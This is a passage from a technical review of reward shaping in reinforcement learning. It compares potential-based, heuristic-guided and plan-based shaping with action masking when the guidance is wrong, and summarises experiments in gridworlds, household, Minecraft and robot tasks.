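Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that potential-based shaping makes poor use of good guidance. Even a perfect potential leaves the agent planning over the full length of the task, although it could choose well by looking one step ahead. Their method therefore also lowers the discount factor. Given a *heuristic* h(s), a guess at the best return available from state s, the agent trains with discount factor λγ and receives, on average, the reward

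r + (1 − λ)γh(s′).

With λ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward and the heuristic's rating of the next state, while λ = 1 leaves the original task unchanged. For values in between, the heuristic replaces part of the long-term reward.

The method gives up policy invariance in exchange for speed, and Cheng and colleagues split the final policy's shortfall into two terms. The *regret* term is the loss from not having fully solved the altered task. (This is a property of one policy, unlike the running total in Golowich and Moitra's work.) The *bias* term is the loss from having altered the task. A lower λ makes the task shorter and easier, so the regret term is easier to reduce, but the bias can grow. If h is within ε of the true best values everywhere, apart from a constant offset, the bias is at most

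((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ))² ε.

The bound is proportional to the heuristic's error, ε. At λ = 0.5, the multiplier is about 30 for γ = 0.9 and 2,550 for γ = 0.99. At λ = 1, the bias is zero for any heuristic, although the bound is still ε. Ordinary potential-based shaping keeps the full discount factor, so it has no bias either, and wrong guidance only makes training take longer.

In the maze, suppose h equals the provider's potentials and the cells on the detour have the same rating as S. At λ = 0.5, waiting at the wall is worth 1.64 in the altered task, compared with 0.42 for taking the detour. The detour becomes the best policy only when λ exceeds about 0.958. Cheng and colleagues raise λ towards 1 during training, which should eventually lead the agent to take the detour. But on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule kept λ close to 0.95, and performance dropped when they set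 it above 0.98. The λ that works best with a good heuristic can therefore be too low to get an agent with a bad heuristic away from the wall.

An inaccurate heuristic can still be useful if it ranks states correctly. Cheng and colleagues show this in a row of ten cells where the agent has to accept a small loss to reach a later gain. They compared heuristics from two policies, one that moves at random and a short-sighted one that earns more from the starting cell. The random policy's values were the better guide because they rose and fell in the same places as the true values. At λ = 0.5, the agent could find the best policy with the random policy's heuristic but not with the short-sighted policy's.

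Cheng and colleagues' analysis favours heuristics that are too low over ones that are too high, while Wiewiora warns about low starting values. Their advice differs because their agents use the number differently. A high starting value makes a Q-learning agent explore, which tests the value. An agent with λ below 1 keeps receiving the heuristic as reward, so experience does not correct an inflated rating. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic *improvable* if no state's rating exceeds the highest total the agent can get by adding the reward for one step to the discounted rating of the state where it lands. Cell D fails this test because its rating is 2 and the highest such total is 1.8. A provider with access to the environment could use this check to find D without knowing the true values.

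In tests on simulated robots, with 30 runs per method, potential-based shaping did worse than training on the original reward, while the paper's proposed method generally learned faster. The paper suggests that shaping changed the scale of the rewards, to which the learning algorithm was sensitive. The algorithm's learning rate and discount factor were tuned for each task, and λ was then tuned for the proposed method, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to shaping.

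### How closely the guidance must bracket the true value

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, describe the quality of guidance by a single number β. In their basic condition, the provider's value Ṽ(s) and the true best value V*(s) satisfy

Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

in every state. With β = 1 the guidance is exact, and with β = 2 the true value can be up to twice the provider's. The formal theorem needs only the right-hand inequality, so it allows overrated states.

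Their algorithm learns a model of the environment and uses bonuses for trying unfamiliar actions in place of a shaping reward. The guidance sets the size of these bonuses and caps the estimated value of each state at βṼ(s). If the cap shows that an action cannot be the best one, the agent soon stops taking it and never explores the states reachable only through it.

The leading term of the regret bound, ignoring logarithms, is

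Hβ Ṽₘₐₓ √(N A T),

where H is the length of an episode, Ṽₘₐₓ the provider's highest value, A the number of actions, T the number of episodes, and N the number of states that the guidance cannot rule out. To bring the average loss per episode below a fixed level, T has to grow with β²N. Doubling β therefore quadruples the number of episodes in the bound, even if N stays the same. N usually grows as well, because a looser cap rules out fewer actions.

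Some mismatches have no finite β. A provider who believes the door is the only way to the goal might rate the detour cells at 0. Those cells have positive true values, but every multiple of 0 is 0, so the cap holds their estimated values at 0 even after the agent has found the goal through them.

Gupta and colleagues tested milder errors by multiplying the true value of each state by a random factor within the range set by β. In an open gridworld, these errors did little harm until β became very large. In mazes with narrow corridors, they slowed learning considerably because there were few routes to the goal and errors along them were hard to avoid. The agent could also learn a suitable β during training with little loss, except when the errors were large.

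Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, found a much narrower range of effects for a different learner, UCRL2, which counts what happens after each action and plans for the most favourable environment consistent with the data. Each step has a shortfall, which is the maximum reward minus the reward received. UCRL2's regret bound depends on the largest expected total shortfall between any two states when travelling by the best route. Dai proved that potential-based shaping can at most double or halve this largest total. A potential that reduces the total shortfall from S to D increases it by the same amount on the return trip.

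Good or bad potentials can therefore change this bound by at most a factor of two. But the result is for average reward without discounting, and it requires the shaped rewards to stay within the original range. The maze potentials don't meet this requirement, since leaving D would give a reward of −1.5. Dai also expects that shaping could matter more for other algorithms, such as those that explore by taking occasional random actions.

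### Good guidance with the wrong offset

A run can fail even when the potential is perfect. Müller and Kudenko used the true best values as the potential in a 25 × 25 gridworld. The shaped reward is then zero for every best action and negative for every other, so the agent only has to find the action in each cell that costs nothing. With all Q-values starting at −1 or at 1, it failed to do this in 100,000 steps. From 0 it learned quickly but took much longer to become stable. The best start was slightly below zero. (The paper prints 0.01 but describes it as pessimistic, which suggests −0.01.)

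The equivalence with starting values explains both failures. Starting at −1 puts every estimate 1 below its true value, and the agent repeats whatever it tried first. If the estimates start at 1, they are all 1 too high. At the settings of the paper's main gridworld tests, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, removing 95% of that excess takes about 598 tries per state-action pair. The grid has roughly 2,500 pairs, so doing this for all of them would take about 1.5 million steps.

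Müller and Kudenko derived a correction that leaves the starting Q-values alone. If an ordinary step earns r and all Q-values start at Q₀, adding

r/(1 − γ) − Q₀

to the potential of every non-final state cancels the arbitrary start. The agent then starts, in effect, from the value of earning r forever plus the provider's original potential. An action that raises the potential enough gains a higher estimate on its first try, and one that lowers it gains a lower estimate. Multiplying the potential by a constant cannot do the same job.

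Experiments tested the correction with a potential based on the exact number of moves to the goal. With a reward only at the goal, they used starting values of −1, 0 and 1 and several offsets for each. Only the matching offset led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that the provider was wrong about the environment, and it is worth trying other offsets before rewriting the guidance.

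The best offset may be different when the guidance points the wrong way, which the gridworld tests did not cover. A matched offset makes the agent abandon an action as soon as it lowers the potential. This saves time if the potential is right, but in the maze it could turn the agent away from the first step of the detour. A somewhat higher starting value would make the agent test more alternatives, but would slow learning when the guidance is good.

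### When an agent can recover

*A study of first-passage time minimization via Q-learning in heated gridworlds* (2021) notes that the convergence proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. In practice, the agent tries an underrated action only when it chooses at random. If 5% of its choices are random and there are four actions, it picks any particular non-preferred action on 1.25% of its visits to a state, so the 14 tries needed to correct most of a simple error take about 1,120 visits. A schedule that stops exploration earlier can make the error permanent.

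*Mistakes also have to be reversible*, at least in their effect on reward. Dai calls an environment recoverable if the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. An environment can meet this definition even if the agent permanently breaks something, provided that the agent can earn just as much afterwards. The Mario task does not meet it within a single attempt, because the ladder breaks. Restarting the episode solves this during training, because the agent can use what it learned on the next attempt. But someone has to provide the restart, which may be expensive for a physical robot or unavailable after deployment.

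*The agent must be able to find the task reward* without the guidance. Unlearning D lowers a false estimate but doesn't show the agent where the real route is. After unlearning the door, the agent still has to search for the detour, much like an agent that never had guidance. Plain Q-learning never reached the goal in the crafting game, so an agent there would still fail even after every effect of a wrong potential was removed.

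The training budget therefore has to cover both the unlearning and the search. Suppose a provider has misplaced ten doors, each beside a cell with three useless actions, and that γ is 0.99 and the learning rate is 0.1. If every potential is as wrong as the one for D, the agent needs about 42,000 updates at the walls to bring the values of those actions down to 0.5. With a budget of 50,000 steps and no replay, that leaves about 8,000 steps for finding the goal.

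## Building shaping rewards from a plan that may be wrong

Listing the steps of a task is easier for most people than choosing a sensible potential for every state. Plan-based shaping turns such a list into potentials that rise each time the agent completes a step. This can shorten the search for the goal in tasks like the crafting game, where an agent without guidance never finds it. Whether the method still works when the plan is wrong depends largely on the potential assigned to states outside the plan and on how fast the potential is made to grow from step to step.

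### From actions to potentials

STRIPS, a planning notation from 1971, describes an environment with facts that are true or false, such as "the robot has a key". Each action has *preconditions*, the facts that must be true before the action is possible, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal.

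Grześ and Kudenko, in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), tested potentials built from such plans in a maze of 13 × 18 cells, divided into five rooms and two halls. The agent has to collect six flags and carry them to a goal cell. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, even if it doesn't have all the flags, and the reward is proportional to the number it has collected.

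Two actions are enough to describe this task. MOVE takes the robot from its current area to an adjacent one, and TAKE picks up a flag in the robot's current area. The planner's model includes which areas connect and which area holds each flag, but nothing about individual cells.

The best plan has 16 actions. A state's potential is the number of the plan step at which its facts hold, so an agent that has made the first two moves and then taken flag C has a potential of 3. The potential stays the same while the agent crosses a room, so it has to learn the path between the doors by itself.

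### What to do with states outside the plan

The maze has 448 combinations of area and collected flags, and the plan passes through only 17 of them. Giving all the others a potential of zero is simplest, but it can trap the agent when the plan is wrong.

Suppose the plan sends the agent from room E, at step 6, through a door into room B, at step 7, but the door does not exist. With γ = 0.99, the agent loses its whole potential of 6 if it leaves room E by any real door, but only 0.06 per step if it stays. It would regain the potential by reaching room B another way, but early in training it has experienced only the loss, so it may stay in room E.

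Grześ and Kudenko instead give a state outside the plan the potential of the last plan state the agent visited. As the agent walks back through room C and the hall, it receives −0.06 per step, the same as for standing still. When it enters room B, it receives 0.99 × 7 − 6 = 0.93.

The agent can reach the same off-plan state from different steps of the plan, so the program stores and reuses the highest potential it has assigned to each such state. Bahrpeyma classifies the method as a fixed potential over a state that includes the agent's position in the plan. This is accurate once the stored values stop rising. Until then, the guarantee requires the formula for changing potentials, which Devlin and Kudenko published four years later. The 2008 definition also makes no exception for the last state of an episode, so that state's potential remains in the return.

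### Four faulty plans in the flag maze

Shaping from a correct plan helped a lot. Grześ and Kudenko trained SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, ten times without shaping, and it never learned to deliver more than one flag. It took flag D and went straight to the goal. With plan-based shaping, it learned to collect all six in some runs. They also tested DynaQ, which learns a model of the environment and also trains on simulated steps. It collected 5.4 flags on average without shaping and all six in every run with it.

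They then introduced four errors into the planner's knowledge:

- *An unknown shortcut.* The maze had a door between rooms E and B that the planner did not know about. This did no harm, because an agent that found the door went from step 6 to step 9 at once and received a large shaping reward.
- *An imaginary door.* The planner believed in a door between E and B that did not exist. The error was destructive for SARSA, but DynaQ came close to the best solution and did better with the faulty plan than without shaping.
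- *A missing goal.* The planner did not know that flag B existed. Only DynaQ with plan-based shaping did better than the plan.
- *A poor order.* The plan collected every flag but involved too much walking. Only DynaQ did better than the plan, and only when its potential also included the number of flags collected.

The imaginary door is the same mismatch as the walled-up door. DynaQ's advantage is consistent with the earlier calculation, which measures unlearning time in updates, because simulated practice provides many updates for each real step. But the paper summarises most of these tests in words, without success rates or learning curves, so the effect sizes are unknown. Grześ and Kudenko considered the results satisfactory for users who want an acceptable policy quickly, and left correcting faulty plans from experience to later work.

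### Keeping only the landmarks

Guan and colleagues handle an unreliable plan by using less of it. Their method, ASGRL, takes a symbolic model of the task and extracts its *landmarks*, the facts that become true in every valid plan, along with any order that all the plans share. It keeps only the goal and the facts that serve as preconditions. For the household robot, this removes the false expectation that the door stays ajar, since no later action requires the door to be ajar.

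The symbolic model has to meet two conditions. The goal facts must hold only in real goal states, and at least one real route to the goal must make the facts true in the order given by some plan. The planned actions don't have to be possible.

A landmark such as "has a key" still doesn't identify the right key. ASGRL therefore learns several skills for each landmark and rewards them for ending in different states. A skill that reaches the landmark receives 1 plus a penalty, which is a weight times the logarithm of the probability that this skill, rather than another, produced the end state. If two skills reach the nearest key equally often, the logarithm is log 0.5 = −0.69 for each. If one of them switches to another key, the logarithm is log 1 = 0 for both. The weighted penalty stays above −1, so reaching the landmark is better than failing.

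A separate controller picks one skill for each landmark and learns from the task reward which combination works. This can also compensate for facts missing from the model. For example, even if the user never mentioned a battery, the controller can learn to choose between a skill that opens the door with a flat battery and one that recharges first.

Guan and colleagues tested ASGRL on household, crafting and Mario tasks with ten runs per method. ASGRL solved all the tasks with high success rates, while every alternative failed, including plan-based shaping that used the number of landmarks reached as the potential.

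### Why plan-based shaping failed in 2022

Müller and colleagues replied that plan-based shaping can work with such plans if the potential meets three requirements. Completing a new step must give a positive reward, staying at the same step must not, and the total reward for reaching the goal must not be negative.

Counting landmarks can violate the last requirement. Just before the household robot reaches its destination, it has reached four landmarks, so its potential is 4. If the final potential is zero, as the guarantee requires, a goal reward of 1 becomes a loss of 3. Müller and colleagues avoid this by setting the potential to the step number divided by the length of the plan, multiplied by the goal reward. With this potential, plan-based shaping performed about as well as ASGRL on the Mario task, and it reliably solved the household task by the end of training.

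However, the two studies differed in how they reduced exploration as well as in the potential. In the 2022 experiments, the shaped agent reduced its random exploration by 0.5% after every episode, whether or not it had reached the goal. Starting from fully random actions, it would take random actions only 5% of the time after 598 episodes. ASGRL's skills reduced their exploration only after a success.

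Müller and colleagues used the success-based schedule for every agent. With this schedule, plain Q-learning, which uses no potential, solved the Mario task within 250,000 steps, although it had failed in the earlier study. The exploration schedule therefore explains at least part of the disagreement. Neither study combined the old potential with the new schedule, so the contribution of the potential remains unclear.

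### How long a bonus lasts

A potential that grows by the same amount at each step has another problem, which appears only in longer plans. Suppose the agent completes a step and its potential rises from Φᵢ to Φᵢ₊₁. It receives γΦᵢ₊₁ − Φᵢ, and then loses (1 − γ)Φᵢ₊₁ on every move until it completes another step. After n such moves, the discounted total is

γΦᵢ₊₁ − Φᵢ + Σ γᵏ(γΦᵢ₊₁ − Φᵢ₊₁) = γⁿ⁺¹Φᵢ₊₁ − Φᵢ,

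where the sum runs from k = 1 to n and telescopes as before. The total is still at least zero if γⁿ⁺¹ ≥ Φᵢ/Φᵢ₊₁. Taking logarithms to base γ reverses the inequality, because γ is below 1, and gives the largest possible n:

n = log_γ(Φᵢ/Φᵢ₊₁) − 1, rounded down.

This is the number of moves the agent can make while searching for the next step before it loses the whole bonus. The number depends only on the ratio of the two potentials, so multiplying all potentials by a constant does not increase it. With a linear potential, the ratio approaches 1 as the plan goes on, so the agent has fewer moves to find each later step.

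Müller and colleagues therefore propose an exponential potential,

Φ(s) = R_G bˢᵗᵉᵖ⁽ˢ⁾ / b^|P|,

where R_G is the goal reward, |P| is the number of steps in the plan, step(s) is the highest step reached, and b is a constant. Final states still have potential zero. The ratio of neighbouring potentials is now 1/b throughout the plan. With γ = 0.99 and their choice of b = 32, the difference is large:

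| Step completed | Moves covered, linear potential | Moves covered, exponential potential |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 67 | 343 |
| From 10 to 11 | 8 | 343 |
| From 99 to 100 | 0 | 343 |

At step 100, the unscaled linear bonus is 0.99 × 100 − 99 = 0. After that step, it penalises the agent for making progress.

The exponential potential requires b to be larger than 1/γ, which is about 1.01 here. In tests on the household task, agents with b below this threshold never succeeded, while those with b above it reached success rates between 0.8 and 1.0. How far b exceeded the threshold made little difference.

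This potential gives very little weight to early steps. In a 15-step plan with b = 32, completing the first step raises the potential to only about 10⁻²¹ of its maximum. A table of Q-values can still rank actions by such small differences, but a neural network probably could not. Müller and colleagues used tables in all their experiments.

### Results on four tasks

Müller and colleagues gave each agent 500,000 training steps and ran each method ten times:

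| Task and error in the plan | Q-learning without a plan | ASGRL | Linear potential | Exponential potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario: relies on a ladder that breaks, omits a key | Reliable within 250,000 steps | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better |
| Household: treats all keys as equal | Reliable in 40% of runs | More reliable than Q-learning | Reliable by the end | Reliable, and faster than linear |
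| Household with ten useless steps added | Same task as above | Slightly slower than above | No success at any time | Highest success rate |
| Minecraft: impossible order | No success | No success | One run, unreliably, at the end | All ten runs, near 1.0 after 150,000 steps |

The ten useless steps come first in the household plan, so the first useful step is number 11. After completing it, an agent with the linear potential has only eight moves before the bonus is gone. Going to the goal is still the best policy, but the agent avoided the later steps and never learned to finish.

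In the Minecraft task, the plan first calls for four pieces of wood, but the agent cannot carry that many. Because the potential depends on the highest step reached, the agent can skip ahead to a later step by turning its first piece of wood into a plank, then fetch more wood when it needs it. ASGRL cannot do this because no real route to the goal follows the planned order, so the task falls outside the conditions that Guan and colleagues set.

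In both longer plans, the errors came early, where the exponential potential gives them little weight. A useless but easily reached step near the end would have almost the full potential, but the experiments did not test a plan with such a step.

The methods may also differ in behaviour fidelity. ASGRL's controller gets an extra reward of 1 for each landmark it completes during training, so it tends to complete as many as it can, whether they are precautions or pointless detours. Neither study measured how often agents kept steps that the user wanted for their own sake.

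### A guarantee about where the agent ends up

Potential-based shaping eventually cancels every bonus it gives, which makes the guidance weak early in training. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021) lets the agent keep its bonuses, but with a weaker guarantee that the best policy may change as long as it still ends in the same region of the state space.

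They define the *final volume* of a task as the smallest set of states in which an agent following the best policy is certain to stay after some finite time. For a robot that has to push a box to a target, this set lies within the states where the box is on the target. A shaping reward is *final-volume-preserving* if the final volume with shaping lies inside the original one. With such a reward, the robot may take a different or slower route, but the box still ends up on the target. Every potential-based reward meets this definition, and so do many others.

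One way to build such a reward is to pay 1 per step in the goal region and at most Δ per step elsewhere, with Δ below 1. An agent that never reaches the goal earns at most Δ/(1 − γ). An agent that can reach it in t steps and stay there earns at least γᵗ⁻¹/(1 − γ). Going to the goal is therefore better whenever

γ > Δ^(1/(t − 1)).

The walled-up door shows how this condition depends on the environment. Suppose the agent receives 0.5 for every step in D, nothing on the detour, and 1 for every step at the goal, where it can stay. With γ = 0.9, waiting at the wall is worth 5 and the six-step detour is worth 5.90. If the detour were two cells longer, it would be worth only 4.78, and waiting at the wall would be the best policy. A provider who underestimates the distance to the goal may therefore choose a discount factor that is too low. If the episode ended at the goal with a single reward of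 1, the detour would be worth 0.590, much less than waiting.

Schubert and colleagues also prove that a lower discount factor is enough if the agent can always reach a state with sufficiently higher reward within a few steps. This condition is realistic when the plan is roughly right, but a wall across the planned path can force the agent through a long stretch of lower-reward states. They acknowledge that a plan that is wrong overall may mislead the agent.

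Their main experiment used a simulated robot that pushed a box across a table, with random movements in 10% of the time steps. They drew up the plan by hand in a model without this noise, so the robot could not follow it exactly. The shaping reward was

½ × (k + 1)/L × exp(−d²/2σ²),

where k is the index of the nearest of the plan's L waypoints, counting from zero, d is the distance to it, and σ = 0.2. The robot earns more when it is further along the plan and closer to it.

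Forty agents were trained with each method. With the new reward, some agents succeeded consistently after about 300 episodes. With potential-based shaping or no shaping, none did so in 1,500 episodes. The new reward also had an advantage in pick-and-place tasks and with a different learning algorithm, although the advantage was small for an easy push. Rewarding only the box's closeness to the target worked best on an easy push, but not on a harder one where the robot first had to move around the box.

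The choice of potential may have put the potential-based agents at an avoidable disadvantage. They used a multiple of the same function as their potential, with γ = 0.9, so a step earned a positive shaping reward only if it raised the potential by more than 11%. If the robot stays on the plan and advances one waypoint per step, the shaping reward reaches zero at the tenth waypoint and is negative after that. Müller and Kudenko show that all positive, continuous potentials have this problem, because an increase smaller than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ produces a negative shaping reward. Schubert and colleagues tried several potentials for the comparison, but none that grew exponentially along the plan.

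A follow-up, *Learning to Execute* (2021), extends the reward from one plan to many, so one agent can learn to use whichever approximate plan it receives. Like the original experiments, it limits the shaping reward to half the goal reward.

Rewards that are not potential-based can also be much less tolerant of errors. In *Learning from Less* (2025), a symbolic planner gives the agent a fixed reward for each action that produces the planned result, and nothing for skipping a step or doing it out of order. With the impossible Minecraft plan, this reward would stop at the second piece of wood.

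### Planning again from wherever the agent is

A single plan leaves most states without a potential of their own. *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025) avoids this problem by using an expert's simplified model of the whole environment, such as a grid of cells with keys, doors and walls. A program finds the lowest-cost route to the goal from the agent's current cell, and the potential is the negative cost of that route. If the agent leaves the route, the program plans again. The agent also receives the next cell on the route, called a subgoal, as an input.

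Grześ and Kudenko had tried a similar potential in the flag maze, with less success. They calculated the value of every combination of area and flags and used those values in place of the plan steps. SARSA did worse with this potential than with less informed shaping. In the first 50 episodes of one run, it visited 202 combinations, compared with 106 under the single plan. So many routes looked promising that it didn't learn any of them quickly, and it ended up with a short route that collected few flags. Jewett and Saisubramanian's tasks have no such reward for partial success, and the subgoal specifies which route the agent should follow.

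They compared two abstractions in simulated worlds with continuous movement, training each method five times. The grid abstraction includes every wall, while the room abstraction records only which room the agent is in and which objects are near it. With the grid, their method had the highest success rates and needed the least training. The room abstraction also worked when the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door. It did poorly in a U-shaped maze and among lava barriers, because the whole arena counts as one room and the potential hardly changes. Without the walls, the guidance was uninformative, but it did not direct the agent towards a particular wrong place.

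Shaping with the grid but without subgoals matched the full method in the U-shaped maze and came close in the key task. It performed poorly when the layout changed from episode to episode. With subgoals, agents trained on simple mazes succeeded in over 90% of harder mazes they had never seen.

Jewett and Saisubramanian prove that their method leaves the best policy unchanged, and they conclude that training would eventually overcome even a very inaccurate abstraction. The proof assumes a learning algorithm that converges to the best policy, and their experiments did not test a deliberately false abstraction. An agent that enters a new maze without further training also cannot learn that a subgoal is wrong.

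Jewett and Saisubramanian found one serious error while designing the grid. A door is thinner than a cell, so a simple grid does not show which side of a locked door the agent is on. The planner may then choose a subgoal on the far side, which the agent cannot reach. They corrected this before the tests by assigning the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring cell.

Unreliable sensors can also cause a program to lose track of the agent's progress. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses this for reward machines, which are small diagrams of a task's stages and the events that lead from one to the next. The method keeps a probability for each stage and uses these probabilities to compute a weighted average of the stages' potentials. If the potential equals the stage number, and the agent has an 80% chance of being at stage 3 and a 20%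 chance of being at stage 2, the potential is 2.8. One false detection then changes the shaping reward less than it would if the program tracked only a single stage. Averaging does not correct the stages, so if the plan is wrong and the agent's stage is certain, the potentials are as misleading as they would be without averaging.

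## Choosing between advice and prohibition

An agent can unlearn a wrong potential, but if the provider turns the same belief into a ban, the agent can't try the banned actions and discover that the belief is wrong. An extra observation is milder than either because it changes neither the reward nor the available actions, and the agent can learn to ignore it.

### What a ban can cost

A neural network agent typically scores each action and converts the scores into probabilities. A mask sets the score of a forbidden action to minus infinity, so its probability becomes zero. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three actions with equal scores. Each has a probability of 1/3, and masking one raises the other two to 1/2 each.

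Most of the actions that programmers mask are impossible anyway, so masking them takes no options away from the agent. When programmers cannot compute such a mask in advance, they penalise invalid actions through the reward instead, according to *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026). Masking becomes risky when a provider masks an action that is possible but looks pointless or dangerous.

Syed gives a short argument that a mask can lower the best achievable value. Suppose that every best policy visits some state s\* and takes action a\* there, and that the mask forbids a\* in s\*. The policies that obey the mask are a subset of all policies, so they cannot beat the best policy overall, and they cannot equal it because every best policy takes the forbidden action. The best achievable value under the mask is therefore strictly lower. If another action or route is equally good, the mask may not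 lower this value.

In the walled-up door example, a provider who believes the door is open might forbid the first step of the detour. This mask confines the agent to the corridor formed by S and D, where its best return is 0 instead of 0.590, however long it trains. A weaker rule might only require the agent to enter D before trying anything else, which lowers the best return by 0.112, to 0.478. The provider's shaping reward only slows training, since the best policy still earns 0.590.

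### The same facts as reward, mask and observation

Syed's key-and-door experiment tests this difference most directly. The guidance comes from a *knowledge graph*, a collection of facts that each link two things by a relation, such as (key, opens, door). Syed generated the graphs artificially and could therefore remove or falsify individual facts. Three facts matter for the task: the agent can pick up keys, keys open doors, and the door blocks the way to the goal.

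The mask applies only to picking up objects and to opening or closing them. If the graph contains any facts about what the agent can pick up, the mask forbids picking up anything else. If it contains none, the mask allows every pickup. The rule for doors works the same way.

The shaping reward uses a potential that adds 0.5 for carrying a key, 1 for an open door in view and 0.5 for the goal in view. The program counts each term only if the graph contains that fact. The third method gives the agent similar information as extra inputs.

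Syed tested whether the graph's content mattered by shuffling it, keeping the number of facts but pairing their subjects and objects at random. The area under the learning curve fell from 0.65 to 0.45 for shaping (p = 0.006) and from 0.69 to 0.34 for masking (p = 0.0001), compared with 0.39 without guidance. The gains therefore depended on the content of the facts and not just on having extra rewards or fewer actions. With the extra inputs, the area was 0.43 for the correct graph, and shuffling made no clear difference.

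### Missing facts and false facts

In a second experiment, with 15 runs per setting, Syed varied how many of the three important facts the graph contained, and whether they were true. The rest of the graph stayed the same. To see why the mask failed, Syed also counted how often it blocked an essential action, meaning picking up the key or opening the door with it, while an agent moved at random:

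| Important facts in the graph | Area with shaping | Area with mask | Essential actions blocked by the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.00 | 81.6% |
| One, correct | 0.53 | 0.27 | 53.3% |
| Two, correct | 0.52 | 0.34 | 28.6% |
| Three, correct | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Three, false | 0.42 | 0.00 | 81.6% |

Without guidance, the area was 0.39. The mask beat that only when it had all three facts. The graph with none of the facts contained no false statement about keys or doors, but the mask still failed because it treated every action that the graph didn't list as useless. An omission therefore did as much damage as an error. In plan-based shaping, by contrast, a missing step is usually one of the milder faults.

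The number of blocked actions is a poor guide to the danger of prohibition. The complete graph blocked 26.2% of all actions but never an essential one, while the false graph blocked only 13.4%.

Syed also tried a *soft mask*, which subtracts a fixed penalty from an action's score. If three actions have equal scores, a penalty of 3 on one of them lowers its probability from 33% to about 2.4%. The agent can still try that action and can learn a score high enough to offset the penalty. In ten runs per setting, the soft mask raised the solve rate from 0.30 to 0.47 with one correct fact and from 0.45 to 0.67 with two, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.89 with all three. With false facts, the agent solved the task only 10% of the time, so in practice a penalty can be almost as restrictive as a ban.

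The experiment tested shaping less severely than it may seem. A false fact such as (key, opens, green) does not match the fact that the potential requires, so the program omits the corresponding term from the potential. With all three facts corrupted, the agent receives little or no shaping reward and learns much like an agent without guidance. It never has to unlearn a potential that draws it to the wrong place. By contrast, the same false fact makes the mask forbid something essential. Syed's results are therefore good evidence that a ban can be disastrous, but they do little to show that misleading advice is harmless.

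### How far Syed's results extend

The evidence comes from a single unreviewed preprint about small gridworlds. Syed did not correct for multiple significance tests, although the two shuffling results would remain significant after a reasonable correction. The false facts were independent of each other, whereas a person with one mistaken belief may get several related facts wrong.

Correct facts did help in other tasks. Syed compared the methods on six tasks, with ten runs each. In the two tasks without keys or doors, all the areas were between 0.75 and 0.91, with or without a graph. In the three hardest key-and-door tasks, the unguided agent scored at most 0.02, while masking scored 0.21 to 0.37 and shaping scored 0.14 to 0.18.

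Changing the learning algorithm made more difference. Masking also helped tabular Q-learning, raising its area from 0.26 to 0.38, but correct shaping lowered it to 0.13. Syed attributes the drop to shaping rewards that are too large compared with the task reward. Wiewiora's equivalence suggests how large shaping rewards could harm a tabular learner. When the agent has the key and can see the open door and the goal, the potential is 2, which is like starting with an estimate about twice the reward for finishing. The size of the shaping rewards is not a full explanation, though, because cutting them to a fifth brought the area back to normal, but the agent still failed the task at the end of training.

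Better processing of the extra inputs might make observation more useful. When Syed trained the policy together with a network that interprets the graph, the area rose from 0.37 to 0.585 on the original task. With ten runs this could be chance (p ≈ 0.14), and the gain disappeared on a larger version of the task. In a test on hospital records of sepsis treatment, neither shaping nor extra inputs made a detectable difference, but the test was weak because two of the five medical concepts that the guidance relied on had no connections in the graph.

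### Advice that is partly wrong

Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, compared shaping and prohibition using advice that was misleading in places. They wrote the advice in temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events, such as "always be in the kitchen". One agent received a shaping reward based on the rule. Another had a *shield*, a mask computed from a rule and a model of the environment. The shield blocked actions that would break the rule.

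The tasks never end, and the agents maximise the average reward per step without discounting. The shaping reward has to change accordingly. Jiang and colleagues use

Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the best action in the next state. Over n steps the terms telescope to the last potential minus the first. Dividing by n makes the contribution vanish as n grows, so the average reward of the best policy stays the same. But because the potential now depends on the action, the learned values no longer rank actions correctly by themselves. The agent must add Φ(s, a) back to each value before choosing.

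In one task, a robot earned reward for finding dirt and was given a rule to stay in the kitchen. When all the dirt was in the kitchen, the shielded robot did well from the start and the shaped robot soon caught up. Jiang and colleagues then added dirt in the corridor. The shielded robot again led at first but never found the new dirt, while the shaped robot learned to sweep the corridor too. A rule to keep a person in view produced the same pattern when the best policy was to let the person out of sight and clean elsewhere.

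A test in a 6 × 6 grid resembles the walled-up door. The advice was to move only down or right towards the goal, but a wall made this impossible from the cells directly above it. The shielded agent could not reach the best average reward. Two shaped agents, one with this advice and one with a potential based on distance to the goal, still learned faster than an unguided agent. Both potentials ignored the wall, so the test provides evidence about misleading potentials, which Syed's experiment does not. But the advice was still correct in most of the grid, and Jiang and colleagues left deliberately harmful advice to later work.

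An inaccurate shield is not always worse than no guidance. In a version of Cart Pole without episodes, the agent earned reward while the pole was upright and the cart was between −2.4 and 2.4 on its track. The inaccurate rule kept the cart between −2 and 2. The shielded agent earned less than the shaped one, but the unguided agent failed to stay in the scoring range in most runs. The narrower range still allows good policies, such as balancing the pole near the centre, so the error probably only reduced the room for swinging the pole up.

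### What prohibition does better

A mask can make learning possible when random exploration would otherwise waste a scarce resource. Stappert and colleagues trained an agent to keep a company's electricity load below a limit by switching off the air conditioning at most three times a day. Each day has 96 steps, and the agent learns only at the end whether it succeeded. An untrained agent that switches off the air conditioning half the time uses up its three switch-offs in about six steps.

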